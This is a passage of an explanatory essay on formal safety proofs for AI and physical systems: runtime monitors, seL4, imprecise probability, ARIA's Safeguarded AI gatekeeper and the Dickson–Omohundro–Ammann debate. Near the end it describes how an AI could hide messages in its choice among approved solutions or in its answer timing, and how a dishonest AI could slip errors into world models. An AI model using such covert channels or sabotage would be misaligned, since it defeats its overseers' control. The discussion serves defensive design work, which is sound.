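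Mitsch and Platzer guarantee safety only if there is a known limit on how far reality can depart from the model. Without that limit, the monitor can only start the fallback as early as possible. Monitoring works best for assumptions that a machine can test before its safety depends on them. For example, a cart that tests its brakes 30 metres from a wall will detect ice in time.

A monitor also has to run on a processor, which cannot calculate exactly with real numbers. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, used VeriPhy, a tool that turns a monitor into machine code and proves that the code is faithful to the model. They tested it on a simulated car that had to follow a path within a given tolerance. The tolerance allowed for differences between the simple model and the more realistic simulator, but more aggressive controllers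 violated the model's assumptions more often. Each violation triggers the fallback, so a monitor based on a model with strict assumptions makes a machine slower and less useful. The guarantee also assumes perfect sensors.

### A self-driving controller in simulation

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applies this approach to Autoware, an open-source self-driving system used on real roads. The study covers only the component that steers the car along a planned path, not those that detect pedestrians or plan the route.

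Autoware's steering and speed calculations were too complicated to verify, so Ishii adapted Bohrer and colleagues' model, in which the controller may choose any curve and acceleration within certain limits. KeYmaera X checked a proof that the car stays close to an arc leading to its next target point, and that if it reaches the target, its speed is in the right range. It also checked a proof that some choice of accelerations will bring the car there. Ishii then ran 163 driving tasks in each of two simulators, divided the recorded drives into short stretches, and checked whether each stretch obeyed the model.

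With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 metres per second, the results were:

| | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Did not meet the theorem's starting conditions | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Obeyed the model and reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Left the model but reached the target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Left the model and missed the target | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Obeyed the model but missed the target | 0% | 0% |

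The zeros in the last row are encouraging, and they held for every tolerance that Ishii tried. But they are test results and do not follow from the theorem, which shows that some choice of accelerations reaches the target, not that Autoware makes that choice. The other rows show that more than a fifth of the stretches in the detailed simulator were outside the theorem's scope, and more than half were with a tolerance of 5 centimetres. The table omits tasks that failed without producing a record. Ishii checked the recordings after the drives, so no fallback ever took control.

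### The seL4 operating system and its hardware

Controllers and monitors are programs, so they depend on the computer that runs them, including its operating system. The best-known verified operating system kernel is seL4. A kernel in this sense is the core of an operating system, unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant, and seL4 keeps other programs from interfering with each other. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved in Isabelle that seL4's code always does what its specification requires. This rules out whole classes of common programming errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

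The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler for some types of processor. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains, including about 340 lines of low-level code on one common type of processor, about 1,200 lines that start the system, and devices that can write to memory directly. The hardware must also behave as described in the formal model. Such a list is useful because it shows engineers where to look for faults, and it is much shorter than the program.

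Some assumptions of this kind have failed on ordinary computers. Most computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. In densely packed chips, heavy use of some cells can disturb their neighbours enough to change the bits stored there. This could let a program alter memory it has no permission to write to, even if every line of the operating system is correct. The time a computation takes can also depend on secret data, so another program on the same machine may be able to learn something about the data by measuring that time. seL4's proof of confidentiality covers information that passes through the kernel's stored data, but not information that leaks through timing.

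Rechecking the proofs with a second proof assistant would not reveal either failure, because neither involves an error in a proof. "A stored bit keeps its value until a program changes it" is an effective model of a chip, just as a constant braking rate is of a brake. Deriving the chip model would require modeling how charge moves through the chip's materials at every permitted temperature. Engineers usually add a margin instead. Many servers use memory that can correct one wrong bit in each small block, and a proof could allow for that many errors. Someone would still have to measure how often real chips exceed that limit.

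## Ways to prove safety from incomplete physics

Engineers can prove things about machines before mathematicians have derived every law from atoms. They can state a law as an assumption, rely only on conservation laws, cover many possible models at once, or leave most of the physical world out of the proof. Each method has drawbacks. The British research agency ARIA planned to combine several of them, but changed course before testing the combination on a physical system.

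### Physical laws as assumptions

Cryptographers have long worked with unproved assumptions. Much of their field depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, so cryptographers assume they do and prove that a design is secure if that is true. Many designs therefore depend on one assumption that many people have tried and failed to refute. Some public-key encryption makes the riskier assumption that factoring large numbers is hard, which would not be true for someone with a large quantum computer.

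For physics, Omohundro likewise recommends making as few unproved assumptions as possible and choosing standard ones that people can test in many settings. One example is molecular chaos, the Boltzmann equation's assumption that molecules about to collide are independent of each other. It would remain an axiom for anything denser than a very thin gas.

An engineering law used as an axiom needs a stated range and error. Take an electric heater in a water bath, with a voltage V of 12 volts, a current I and a nominal resistance R of 10 ohms. Ohm's law could enter the proof as

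|V − IR| ≤ 0.02·IR, while the water is between 0 and 80 °C.

The heater then supplies at most 14.7 watts. Suppose also that the room is at 20 °C and that the bath loses at least 0.3 watts for every degree it is warmer than the room. Above 69 °C, the bath loses more heat than the heater supplies, so water that starts below that temperature never rises above it.

The proof assumes Ohm's law only up to 80 °C and uses it to show that the water stays below that temperature. This is not circular, because the law would hold until the water reached 80 °C. To get there, the water would have to warm from 69 to 80 °C while losing more heat than it gained, which is impossible.

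However, a false assumption can invalidate the whole proof. If someone insulates the bath, it may lose only 0.2 watts per degree, and the water could pass 80 °C even though Ohm's law still holds. Assumptions can also contradict each other, and a verifier could then accept a proof of any claim. Engineers can rule this out by finding one example that satisfies all the assumptions. Here, a bath that stays at 68 °C, with a resistance of exactly 10 ohms and a loss of exactly 0.3 watts per degree, satisfies them all.

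Another risk, which Omohundro considers unlikely, is that a very capable AI might control matter finely enough to violate an assumption such as molecular chaos. He would like a justified probability that each assumption is true, but knows of no accepted way to calculate one.

### Bounds from conservation laws

The limit on how far a phone battery can warm a litre of water came from conservation of energy alone, with no model of the phone. Similarly, a capacitor that stores 50 joules can warm a gram of water by at most about 12 degrees Celsius, because each degree takes about 4.18 joules.

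This limit does not hold for every clear liquid. A gram of 3 percent hydrogen peroxide solution looks like water, but it releases about 87 joules when the peroxide breaks down into water and oxygen, enough to warm it by about 20 degrees without any energy from the capacitor. Energy is still conserved, but the calculation left out the chemical energy in the liquid.

Heat can also come from the surroundings. A heat pump uses energy to move heat from a colder place to a warmer one. In a room at 20 °C, an ideal heat pump would need only about 39 joules to heat a gram of water from room temperature to its boiling point. The 12-degree limit therefore also assumes that no heat enters from outside.

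Conservation of energy by itself gives only an equation:

energy gained by the water = energy lost by the device + energy from elsewhere.

Turning this into a safety bound requires limits on both terms on the right. The energy a device can lose depends on what changes its materials can undergo. A capacitor's plastic casing, for example, can release tens of kilojoules per gram if it burns. The claim that a device can release at most 50 joules therefore depends on its chemistry as well as its electrical properties.

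Such bounds are also crude, because they limit the total energy but not where it goes. Fifty joules spread through a bucket of water would be hard to detect, but a small steel ball carrying 50 joules could kill someone. Conservation laws work best when the danger depends on the total. For example, a tank that holds two kilograms of chlorine can leak at most two kilograms.

### Sets of models

When measurements leave several models possible, a verifier can require a proof that covers all of them. The proof about the braking cart, for example, covered a range of braking rates. Imprecise probability does the same for chance events. It uses a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, to represent Knightian uncertainty, which no single distribution can describe.

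*Robust Model Checking with Imprecise Markov Reward Models* (2021) defines the upper expectation of a quantity as its largest average over such a set. If the quantity is 1 when harm occurs and 0 otherwise, its average is the probability of harm. The verifier then reports the worst case,

P̄(harm) = the largest value of P(harm) for any distribution P in the set.

*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) uses the example of a robot whose moves each succeed with a probability somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose the robot has to cross a corridor in two moves, and a failed move leaves it where it was. The chance that it does not get across is 1 − p₁p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success probabilities. This chance changes linearly with each probability when the other is fixed, so the worst case lies at the ends of the intervals. Only four combinations need checking:

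| First move succeeds | Second move succeeds | Chance of not crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.19 |

The verifier would report 0.64. Thirty uncertain probabilities would give about a billion combinations. The same paper describes a faster method, which starts from one distribution and repeatedly adjusts it to make the outcome worse. This method works well for finding dangerous cases, but it can stop before reaching the worst one, so a safety proof also needs a proved upper limit.

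Limits for single actions add up over many actions. If every model in the set gives each action at most a 10⁻⁶ chance of causing harm, whatever happened before it, then the chance of any harm over 10,000 actions is at most

10,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.01, or 1 percent.

This bound holds even if the accidents are not independent, but after a million actions it reaches 100 percent and is useless. A system that acts once a second for a year would need a limit of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per action to keep the total below 1 percent.

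### Choosing the set

Someone has to decide which models belong in the set, and test data can supply a range. If 1,000 independent tests produce no failures, the failure probability is below about 0.3 percent at 95 percent confidence. Supporting a limit of 10⁻⁶ would take about three million tests without a failure, under the same conditions as real use. For rare failures, engineers therefore usually need a model of the cause as well as tests.

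The set may still leave out the true model. If an engineer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it does, a proved limit of 1 percent on the risk justifies an overall limit of only about 6 percent.

Widening the set makes an omission less likely but also makes the worst case worse. If the robot's moves could succeed with any probability from 0 to 1, the worst-case chance of not crossing would be 1. A verifier with a limit of 0.25 would reject the plan, as it would with the original range. If more tests narrowed the range to between 0.88 and 0.9, the worst case would fall to about 0.23, and the verifier could approve the plan. With a wide enough set, even doing nothing might lead to harm, so the verifier would reject every option.

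ARIA's original programme thesis, written by Dalrymple, partly solves this by counting only harm that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing, so inaction always passes. But useful actions still fail if the set of models includes one in which each of them is dangerous.

Another way to narrow the set is to weigh models by the evidence for them. Suppose that, given the data, one theory has a 99 percent probability and predicts no harm, while a second has a 1 percent probability and predicts a 10 percent chance of harm. The average chance of harm is 0.1 percent, but the worst case is 10 percent. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proposes an approach between these two, in which the verifier looks for theories that are still plausible given the data and predict a lot of harm. New observations can then rule out a theory that wrongly predicts harm. This works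 only if the true theory is among those considered and does not start with a negligible probability.

Planning for the worst case also becomes harder as new information arrives, because a plan that looked best at the start may no longer look best. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decisions under Knightian uncertainty, handles this by tracking the value of outcomes that are no longer possible. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements it for finite problems by adding an offset to each probability distribution.

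### Software, hardware designs and enclosed facilities

A proof needs much less physics if it covers only a program. Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, gives an example in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026). Developers of Lean used general-purpose AI to write a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. That specification is short, and checking it takes no knowledge of materials or the weather. The proof covers only the Lean version, not the older code that most computers run.

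AI has made proofs about existing code practical on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Because the proofs cover compiled code, they do not depend on the compiler being correct. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts their total length at 180 million lines, which is about 1.5 million per library. By comparison, the original proof of the seL4 operating system kernel took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code.

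This restriction leaves out many dangers. ARIA's May 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals covers only "pure cyber" attacks, which work by sending data through wires. It excludes attacks that rely on deceived employees, compromised suppliers, misconfigured systems, or physical effects such as a chip's power use. ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30 to 40 percent of the total cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs about software would leave most of that cost in place.

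Proofs about hardware designs go one level lower and show that a chip's circuits carry out its instructions correctly. They still assume that the manufactured chip matches the design and that its transistors work.

An enclosed facility also makes some physical proofs manageable. Suppose a robot arm can reach two metres in any direction, a fence stands three metres from its base, and opening the gate cuts the power. Someone entering at up to 2 metres per second takes at least half a second to get within reach. If the arm always stops within that time, it cannot hit them, and the proof requires no further model of human behaviour. The fence must also stop anything the arm throws. A two-kilogram part moving at 5 metres per second carries 25 joules, and engineers can test whether the panels withstand more than that.

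But many products are useful only outside the facility. A proof might show that no untested chemical leaves a sealed laboratory, but people will eventually take the drugs developed there. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

### ARIA's original plan

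Dalrymple founded ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme on the belief that people could eventually build models that "comprehensively capture the physical phenomena and social affordances that underpin human flourishing" (Dalrymple, 2023, *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need*). ARIA's narrower first goal was to have a working demonstration in at least one area, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain, by the end of the programme.

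The original thesis combined most of these methods in a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI control a system only within proved limits. It was to work as follows:

1. AI models help experts write a mathematical model of the system and a safety specification, which people then audit.
2. Other AI models search for a proof that the probability of harm stays below a limit, and a formally verified program checks it.
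3. A further training process produces a controller that is easier to verify.
4. While the controller runs, monitors compare its surroundings with the model, and a more cautious backup takes over if verification fails.

The modelling language was meant to handle ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty together, so that the verifier could search for the worst case among possibilities that nobody could assign a probability to. The thesis also limited applications to systems that scientists already understood and could measure, and that stayed predictable despite small errors in their starting state. These conditions exclude many of the hardest cases, including long-range prediction of chaotic systems and biology that is not yet understood.

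### Changes to the programme and results so far

ARIA gave the programme £59 million. The programme's June 2026 project page lists 22 theory projects that ARIA funded on modelling languages, imprecise probability and proofs. In 2025 ARIA also offered £14.2 million for the software platform (Innovate UK Business Connect, *ARIA*) and backed nine teams to prepare applications (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

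In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part, which would have given £18 million to a single non-profit. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have the needed abilities anyway. ARIA put the money into the tools instead. It later dropped the planned second round of physical applications in favour of cybersecurity, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

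| Part of the programme | Original plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Languages for models, specifications and proofs | At least seven of the 22 projects closed, others still running |
| Software platform | Tools for writing and checking models and proofs | Expanded, with a wider range of uses |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one organisation | Cancelled |
| Physical applications | Preparatory projects, then full demonstrations | Preparatory projects allowed to finish, second round dropped |
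| Cybersecurity | No separate part | Eight projects with £22 million |

ARIA attributed the change to the pace of AI and the urgency of cyberattacks, not to a failure to model physical systems, so the change is weak evidence about whether the original method could work. Because of the change, ARIA has not run the test that would have provided strong evidence.

The clearest published result on the physical side concerns pharmaceutical supply chains. According to ARIA's programme page, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes, and identified promising uses. The team is now working with companies to build and test systems. As of 2 December 2026, the page listed no operating physical system with a proved limit on the probability of harm.

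The first projects under the cybersecurity call were scheduled to start in September 2026. They work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building and proving, one for an independent team to attack the result, and one for review. The attacks are meant to find problems the proofs don't catch, such as a requirement missing from a specification or an assumption that fails in practice. Ammann's longer-term goals still include physical systems and imprecise probability, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

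## The dispute over proving AI actions safe

ARIA dropped its full physical demonstrations before running them, so the dispute over such plans still rests mostly on argument. Andrew Dickson wrote the most detailed criticism, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, in August 2024. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules from which a computer could deduce what will happen, and that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting state of a human body well enough to apply them. He also argues that engineers' models of bridges and drones give estimates rather than the guarantees that advocates promise.

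Dickson illustrates what formal verification can do with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but no proof covered the landing itself. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 percent of the failure risk of Mars missions, so even perfect proofs about code would not reduce the other 80 percent. Dickson adds that proofs about physical machines would be worth a great deal of money, so if they were practical, examples would be easy to name. A few do exist, such as the aircraft collision-avoidance theorems, but they concern simplified models with very few changing quantities.

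### Carroll's claim that the everyday laws are known

Omohundro answered that physicists do have a complete formal understanding of the fundamental laws, and cited the physicist Sean Carroll in support. Carroll's *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) argues that the Standard Model, together with general relativity for weak gravity, underlies everything people encounter in ordinary life. Frank Wilczek had named this combination the Core Theory. According to *Physics in 100 Years* (2015), experiments have tested its equations far more accurately, and under far more extreme conditions, than chemistry, biology or engineering needs.

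Carroll's argument starts from the fact that a quantum field theory with a cutoff is valid for energies per particle below that cutoff. Accelerators have thoroughly explored collisions up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts. Breaking a carbon-carbon bond takes 3.6 electronvolts, and Carroll sets a generous upper limit of 10⁹ electronvolts for everyday life. Unknown physics above the cutoff can add terms to the known laws, but their effects should shrink as a power of the energy divided by the cutoff. A term that shrinks as the square would change chemistry, at around 10 electronvolts, by about one part in 10²⁰.

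The remaining possibility is an undiscovered particle or force. Carroll addresses it with crossing symmetry, a property of quantum field theory that links how strongly a particle scatters off electrons to how readily colliding electrons and positrons create it. Anything that noticeably affects ordinary matter should therefore turn up in accelerators. Measurements at CERN rule out an unknown particle lighter than about 4 × 10¹⁰ electronvolts that interacts with matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact so weakly that, of the roughly 10²¹ that pass through a person in a lifetime, about one hits an atom. Stable particles too heavy for accelerators to make could number at most about three per litre of space, because more would outweigh the dark matter. A new force that reaches further than a tenth of a millimetre would have to be weaker than gravity.

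One commenter on Dickson's post offered to bet against Carroll's claim "at pretty high odds". The commenter expected at least one common experience to depend on physics that nobody yet understands, and would have conceded to a broad consensus of physicists. The commenter argued that nobody can calculate what the Standard Model predicts for turbulence or most manufacturing, so a conflict could go unnoticed. The small errors in Newton's theory of gravity also looked like noise until Einstein had a better theory.

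Carroll's paper answers the comparison with Newton. Newton's law gave no indication of where it would fail, but a field theory with a cutoff does, provided that quantum mechanics, relativity and locality hold. Carroll admits that they might not. A force could in principle appear when particles form a human brain and not when the same particles form a cantaloupe. Page (2020), in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings*, makes the related point that there is virtually no direct evidence on whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. These gaps are real, but nobody has found a phenomenon that requires such exceptions, and the commenter would probably lose the bet.

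### From known laws to their consequences

Winning the bet would not help Omohundro's side much, though. Carroll claims only that one level of description is complete, and calls it "ludicrous" to say the same of higher levels such as psychology or economics. *Future Summary*, an earlier essay on the theory of matter, concedes in a footnote that physicists can deduce numerical results directly from the fundamental laws only in special, simple cases.

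In the same discussion, the commenter who had offered the bet argued that someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen ice could not predict how water freezes under pressure. Another commenter answered that a computer with unlimited power would calculate the right freezing point from the Standard Model alone. Both statements can be true, because the laws may determine a result that nobody can work out from them. A verifier needs an actual derivation with a proved limit on the error, and mathematicians cannot yet prove even that realistic atoms form crystals at their lowest energy.

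Dickson's premise is therefore wrong about the fundamental laws and right about most of chemistry and biology. Omohundro's second, stronger reply is that engineers use a stack of models rather than calculating from the bottom up. Experiments and the layer below justify each layer. A chip designer works with digital circuits, which rest on rules for physical layout, which rest on the electrical behaviour of the materials. A proof can start at any layer that has reliable rules. Such rules exist for circuits and steel beams, but nobody has comparable rules for how an unfamiliar protein affects a human body.

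### Starting conditions and bounds

Dickson supports the objection about measurement with the example of scientists at Google, who took years to map about one millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would fill about 1.4 million petabytes, and people would still need to correct its errors.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (early 2025) argues that only exact predictions need complete starting data. A model may leave a temperature unspecified as long as it correctly implies that the temperature stays below 50 degrees. Omohundro gives the example of a mass on a spring, whose energy ½mv² + ½kx² stays constant if there is no friction or outside force. If k = 100 newtons per metre and the energy is at most 2 joules, the spring can never stretch beyond 0.2 metres. The proof needs no information about how the motion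 began except an upper limit on the energy.

The reply succeeds when some bound is both true and tight enough to be useful. Ammann accepts that this restricts the plan to well-understood systems without much chaos, as ARIA's original thesis did, and that it excludes chatbots. Ammann also cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its simulator represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. This shows how much detail a model can omit, but nobody proved a limit on the error, so it is only weak evidence that proofs could omit as much.

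### Estimates and guarantees

Dickson interprets the advocates as promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that this misdescribes the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, in which the guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm. Ammann makes the same point and adds that a proof may cover only a short period, after which the AI needs new approval to continue.

This reading of the paper is correct, but Dickson answered that for the threats people care about most, only a limit very close to zero would be interesting. A DNA synthesizer that makes a dangerous pathogen 1 percent of the time, for example, would not be reassuring.

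The two sides also mean different things by probability. Suppose one sequence in a million gets past a synthesizer's check. A customer who orders at random will almost never order it, but an attacker who knows the flaw will order that sequence, and the check will fail every time. Omohundro accepts this distinction. Probabilities suit events that an adversary cannot influence, such as the random failure of a part, but the theorem has to hold in every case for anything an adversary can choose.

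### Dickson's DNA synthesizer

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that an AI for biochemical design would produce nothing unless it was "provably safe for humans". Dickson asks what such a proof would involve for their DNA synthesizer. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022 researchers in Illinois simulated a single, unusually simple cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a whole body for a year would take roughly 10¹⁸ times as much computing, even if every human cell were as simple as that one.

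Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, reaches the same conclusion in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds says that meeting the request would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because biologists do not yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

The advocates have given two different replies. Omohundro, in a comment on Ammann's post, denies that the plan ever involved judging sequences automatically. A biosafety board would draw up a list L of permitted sequences, and the theorem would be

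for every sequence s, if the machine makes s, then s is in L.

This statement concerns software, digital signatures and tamper-resistant hardware, not biology. Enforcing it would stop an unfamiliar pathogen, which a list of known threats might miss. The biological judgment is left to the board, which must approve every new sequence before anyone can use it and consider whether a customer could join several permitted fragments into something dangerous. The list of approved sequences is a sensible safeguard, but it is much more modest than what the sentence in the 2023 paper describes.

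Dickson's further objection, which applies even to the list, is that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a machine is the one the proof describes, with no hidden circuits or manufacturing faults. Ammann answers that cryptographic signatures can tie a proof to a particular device, but concedes that this requires trust in the device's hardware. Inspectors would have to establish that the hardware can be trusted.

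Ammann's own reply is to simplify the biology. A virus has to enter a cell before it can infect anyone. For each pair of a viral protein and a protein on the surface of human cells, one could model a patch of membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres and check whether the pair lets the virus in. If no pair does, the virus is harmless to people. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts in order to err on the safe side.

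This takes far less computation than simulating a body, but it is still very hard. Pairing 30 viral proteins with 3,000 surface proteins gives 90,000 pairs, and half a sphere of water with that radius contains about 200 million atoms. Proved energy bounds are loose even for a molecule with one electron. Checking pairs separately could also wrongly pass HIV, which attaches to one surface protein, changes shape, and then needs a second protein to get in. Ammann says the whole scheme is too hard for current capabilities. The evidence so far supports Dickson on proving an arbitrary sequence harmless, but it also supports Omohundro's claim that a synthesizer can be made much safer without such a proof.

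### Whether a world model only moves the problem

Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that anyone who proves an AI safe relative to a world model must still show that the model matches the world, so the proof moves the problem without solving it. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or would not happen. Jobst Heitzig raised a similar worry in a reply to Omohundro's *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (2024), arguing that proofs apply only to formal models and every model is wrong to some extent, so it is unclear what a proof guarantees. Heitzig also doubts that probabilities suit human behaviour or unique catastrophes, and suggests reasoning about the worst case instead.

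Ammann agrees that the guarantee concerns a model, but argues that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that this one requires people to write them down where others can check them. Ammann largely agrees with Heitzig's second point, and also wants models that allow for uncertainty without probabilities.

Moving a problem can be worthwhile if that makes it easier. For the braking cart, the question "Will it hit the wall?" becomes questions about the weakest braking rate, the longest delay and the accuracy of a sensor, and an engineer can test all three. For a new drug, the list would include every way the drug might affect a body, and checking that is no easier than answering the original question. The objection therefore fails for some machines but holds for much of biology.

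*All of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Comments + Replies*, a page of forum comments, includes a rejoinder to Ammann. In it, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when they argue that the plan is feasible, but about the dangers of advanced AI in general when they argue that it is important. This is a fair criticism. Ammann had already responded to it by arguing that many narrow applications could add up, particularly if they protect power grids and water supplies. Nobody has measured how much of the danger they would remove.

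In the same comment, which also appears under Ammann's post, the commenter calls the agenda "vaporware" and argues that run-time monitoring would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. The argument about monitoring is mistaken, because the theorem is conditional and the monitor checks whether its conditions still hold. On the charge of vaporware, Hatfield-Dodds asked to see a demonstration project, and there still isn't one for a physical system because ARIA changed course.

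### The adversary argument

The advocates' best argument, made by Omohundro, is that a very capable AI would deliberately search for rare faults, so a complex system without a proof of safety is probably unsafe. Engineers usually test a system, fix the faults that appear, and accept that some rare ones remain, which is reasonable when faults occur by chance. Testing can find flaws, but it cannot show that none are left unless it covers every possible input.

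Some advocates go further and argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that any system that is really safe has a proof of safety. The theorem does not support this conclusion, because it guarantees proofs only for statements that hold in every structure satisfying the axioms. A safety statement can be true of the system people have in mind but false in another such structure. For example, some programs run forever although no proof from the axioms shows that they do. The more modest conclusion, that designers should build systems whose safety they can prove, does not need the theorem.

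The adversary argument applies to safety proofs too, because a capable opponent will attack whatever the theorem assumes. Omohundro notes that an engineer's model of the stiffness of steel beams may be excellent, but someone can make it false by tampering with how the beams are made. He suggests encoding engineers' design rules in Lean and proving that each new bridge obeys them. A commenter replied that those rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could probably obey every rule and still succeed. Omohundro agreed that today's practices would not withstand powerful adversaries, and proposed that formal models also include the ways their assumptions could fail.

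It is unclear where this process would stop. If Carroll is right that undiscovered particles either require enormous accelerators or barely affect matter, it probably need not go below the Core Theory. Ammann likewise limits the plan to AI systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. The weak points are in the layers between the Core Theory and the top layer, such as memory chips whose cells disturb each other, where the laws are known but nobody has derived all their consequences. An opponent who can act only through a digital connection faces just the top layer, and there the adversary argument is a strong reason to use proofs. If the opponent can also touch the machine or its supply chain, a proof helps only to the extent that its model of the attack is complete.

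An AI could also hide messages in its approved solutions. If 1,024 delivery schedules all meet the specification, its choice among them can carry 10 bits, and a thousand such choices can carry over a kilobyte. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only acceptable one. The AI can then only answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A commenter noted that the time it takes to answer could also carry information. Most practical tasks have many good solutions, so the designers would need an extra rule to select one.

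### A formula for "no one is injured"

Even a perfect world model would leave the question of what counts as harm. The obvious specification for an action a is

for every history h in M(a), every person p in h and every time t up to T, Injured(p, t, h) is false,

where M(a) is the set of histories that the model allows after the action, and T is how far ahead the proof looks.

Every term in the formula needs a definition. If the model describes the world as atoms, someone has to specify which collections of atoms are people, even though bodies constantly exchange atoms with their surroundings. The definition of "injured" must include burns, exclude haircuts, and settle whether a blood test counts, since it deliberately damages a vein. If T is one day, the formula misses cancers that asbestos causes decades later, but extending T to 50 years means the model has to cover 50 years.

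The formula is also too strict. In any large city somebody will get hurt today whatever the AI does, so the statement is false for every action, and for doing nothing. One can try to count only the people who would otherwise have been unharmed. But suppose a delivery robot makes a driver wait two seconds at a crossing. That changes which cars meet at every later junction, and eventually it may change who is in an accident. Under this version the robot could hardly ever move. Comparing probabilities is more sensible:

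P(someone is injured | a) ≤ P(someone is injured | no action) + ε.

Proving this would take a model of the city's traffic that is accurate to within ε.

Ammann proposes listing physical states that the system must not enter, instead of relying on a general notion of harm. For a robot arm, the specification might be that no contact force exceeds 100 newtons and no surface is hotter than 45 °C. Sensors can measure both quantities, and a verifier can reason about them. The claim that these limits prevent injury rests on medical evidence, which may not hold for a person with brittle bones. The list also does not cover a tool that the arm drops.

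This approach works when measurable conditions cover nearly all the ways a machine can hurt people, as they may for a robot arm behind a fence. It fails for Dickson's example of misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead millions when it carries a false caption but be harmless in an archive, so no property of the image distinguishes the two cases.

### AI-written proofs

In 2024 Dickson expected AI to help find proofs, but argued that writing the model and the specification, which comes first, is harder, and that an AI able to do it would arrive too late to make anyone safe. Ammann replied that AI assistants could help experts write models, suggest corrections and point out surprising consequences, much as they already helped programmers. At the time, AI success rates on a standard set of competition problems had risen from 26 to 63 percent in a year. Omohundro cited experts who expected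 AI to prove theorems at a doctoral level by 2026.

The proofs about fluids and Yang-Mills theory show that that forecast was too cautious. The objection to these plans that formal proofs take too much labour is now much weaker. AI-written proofs about compiled software also support the advocates' claim that security can improve on a large scale.

Faster provers do much less to answer Dickson's main objection, because they do not measure a patient or establish that a protein is harmless. Ammann does not want AI to write world models without supervision, because a mistaken or dishonest system could introduce an error that the proof would never reveal. People therefore have to audit the models, which takes time and expertise, as the Yang-Mills review showed. In a good test, an AI would help build a model of a real machine, independent experts would audit the model, and a hostile team would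 then look for physical behaviour that it excludes.
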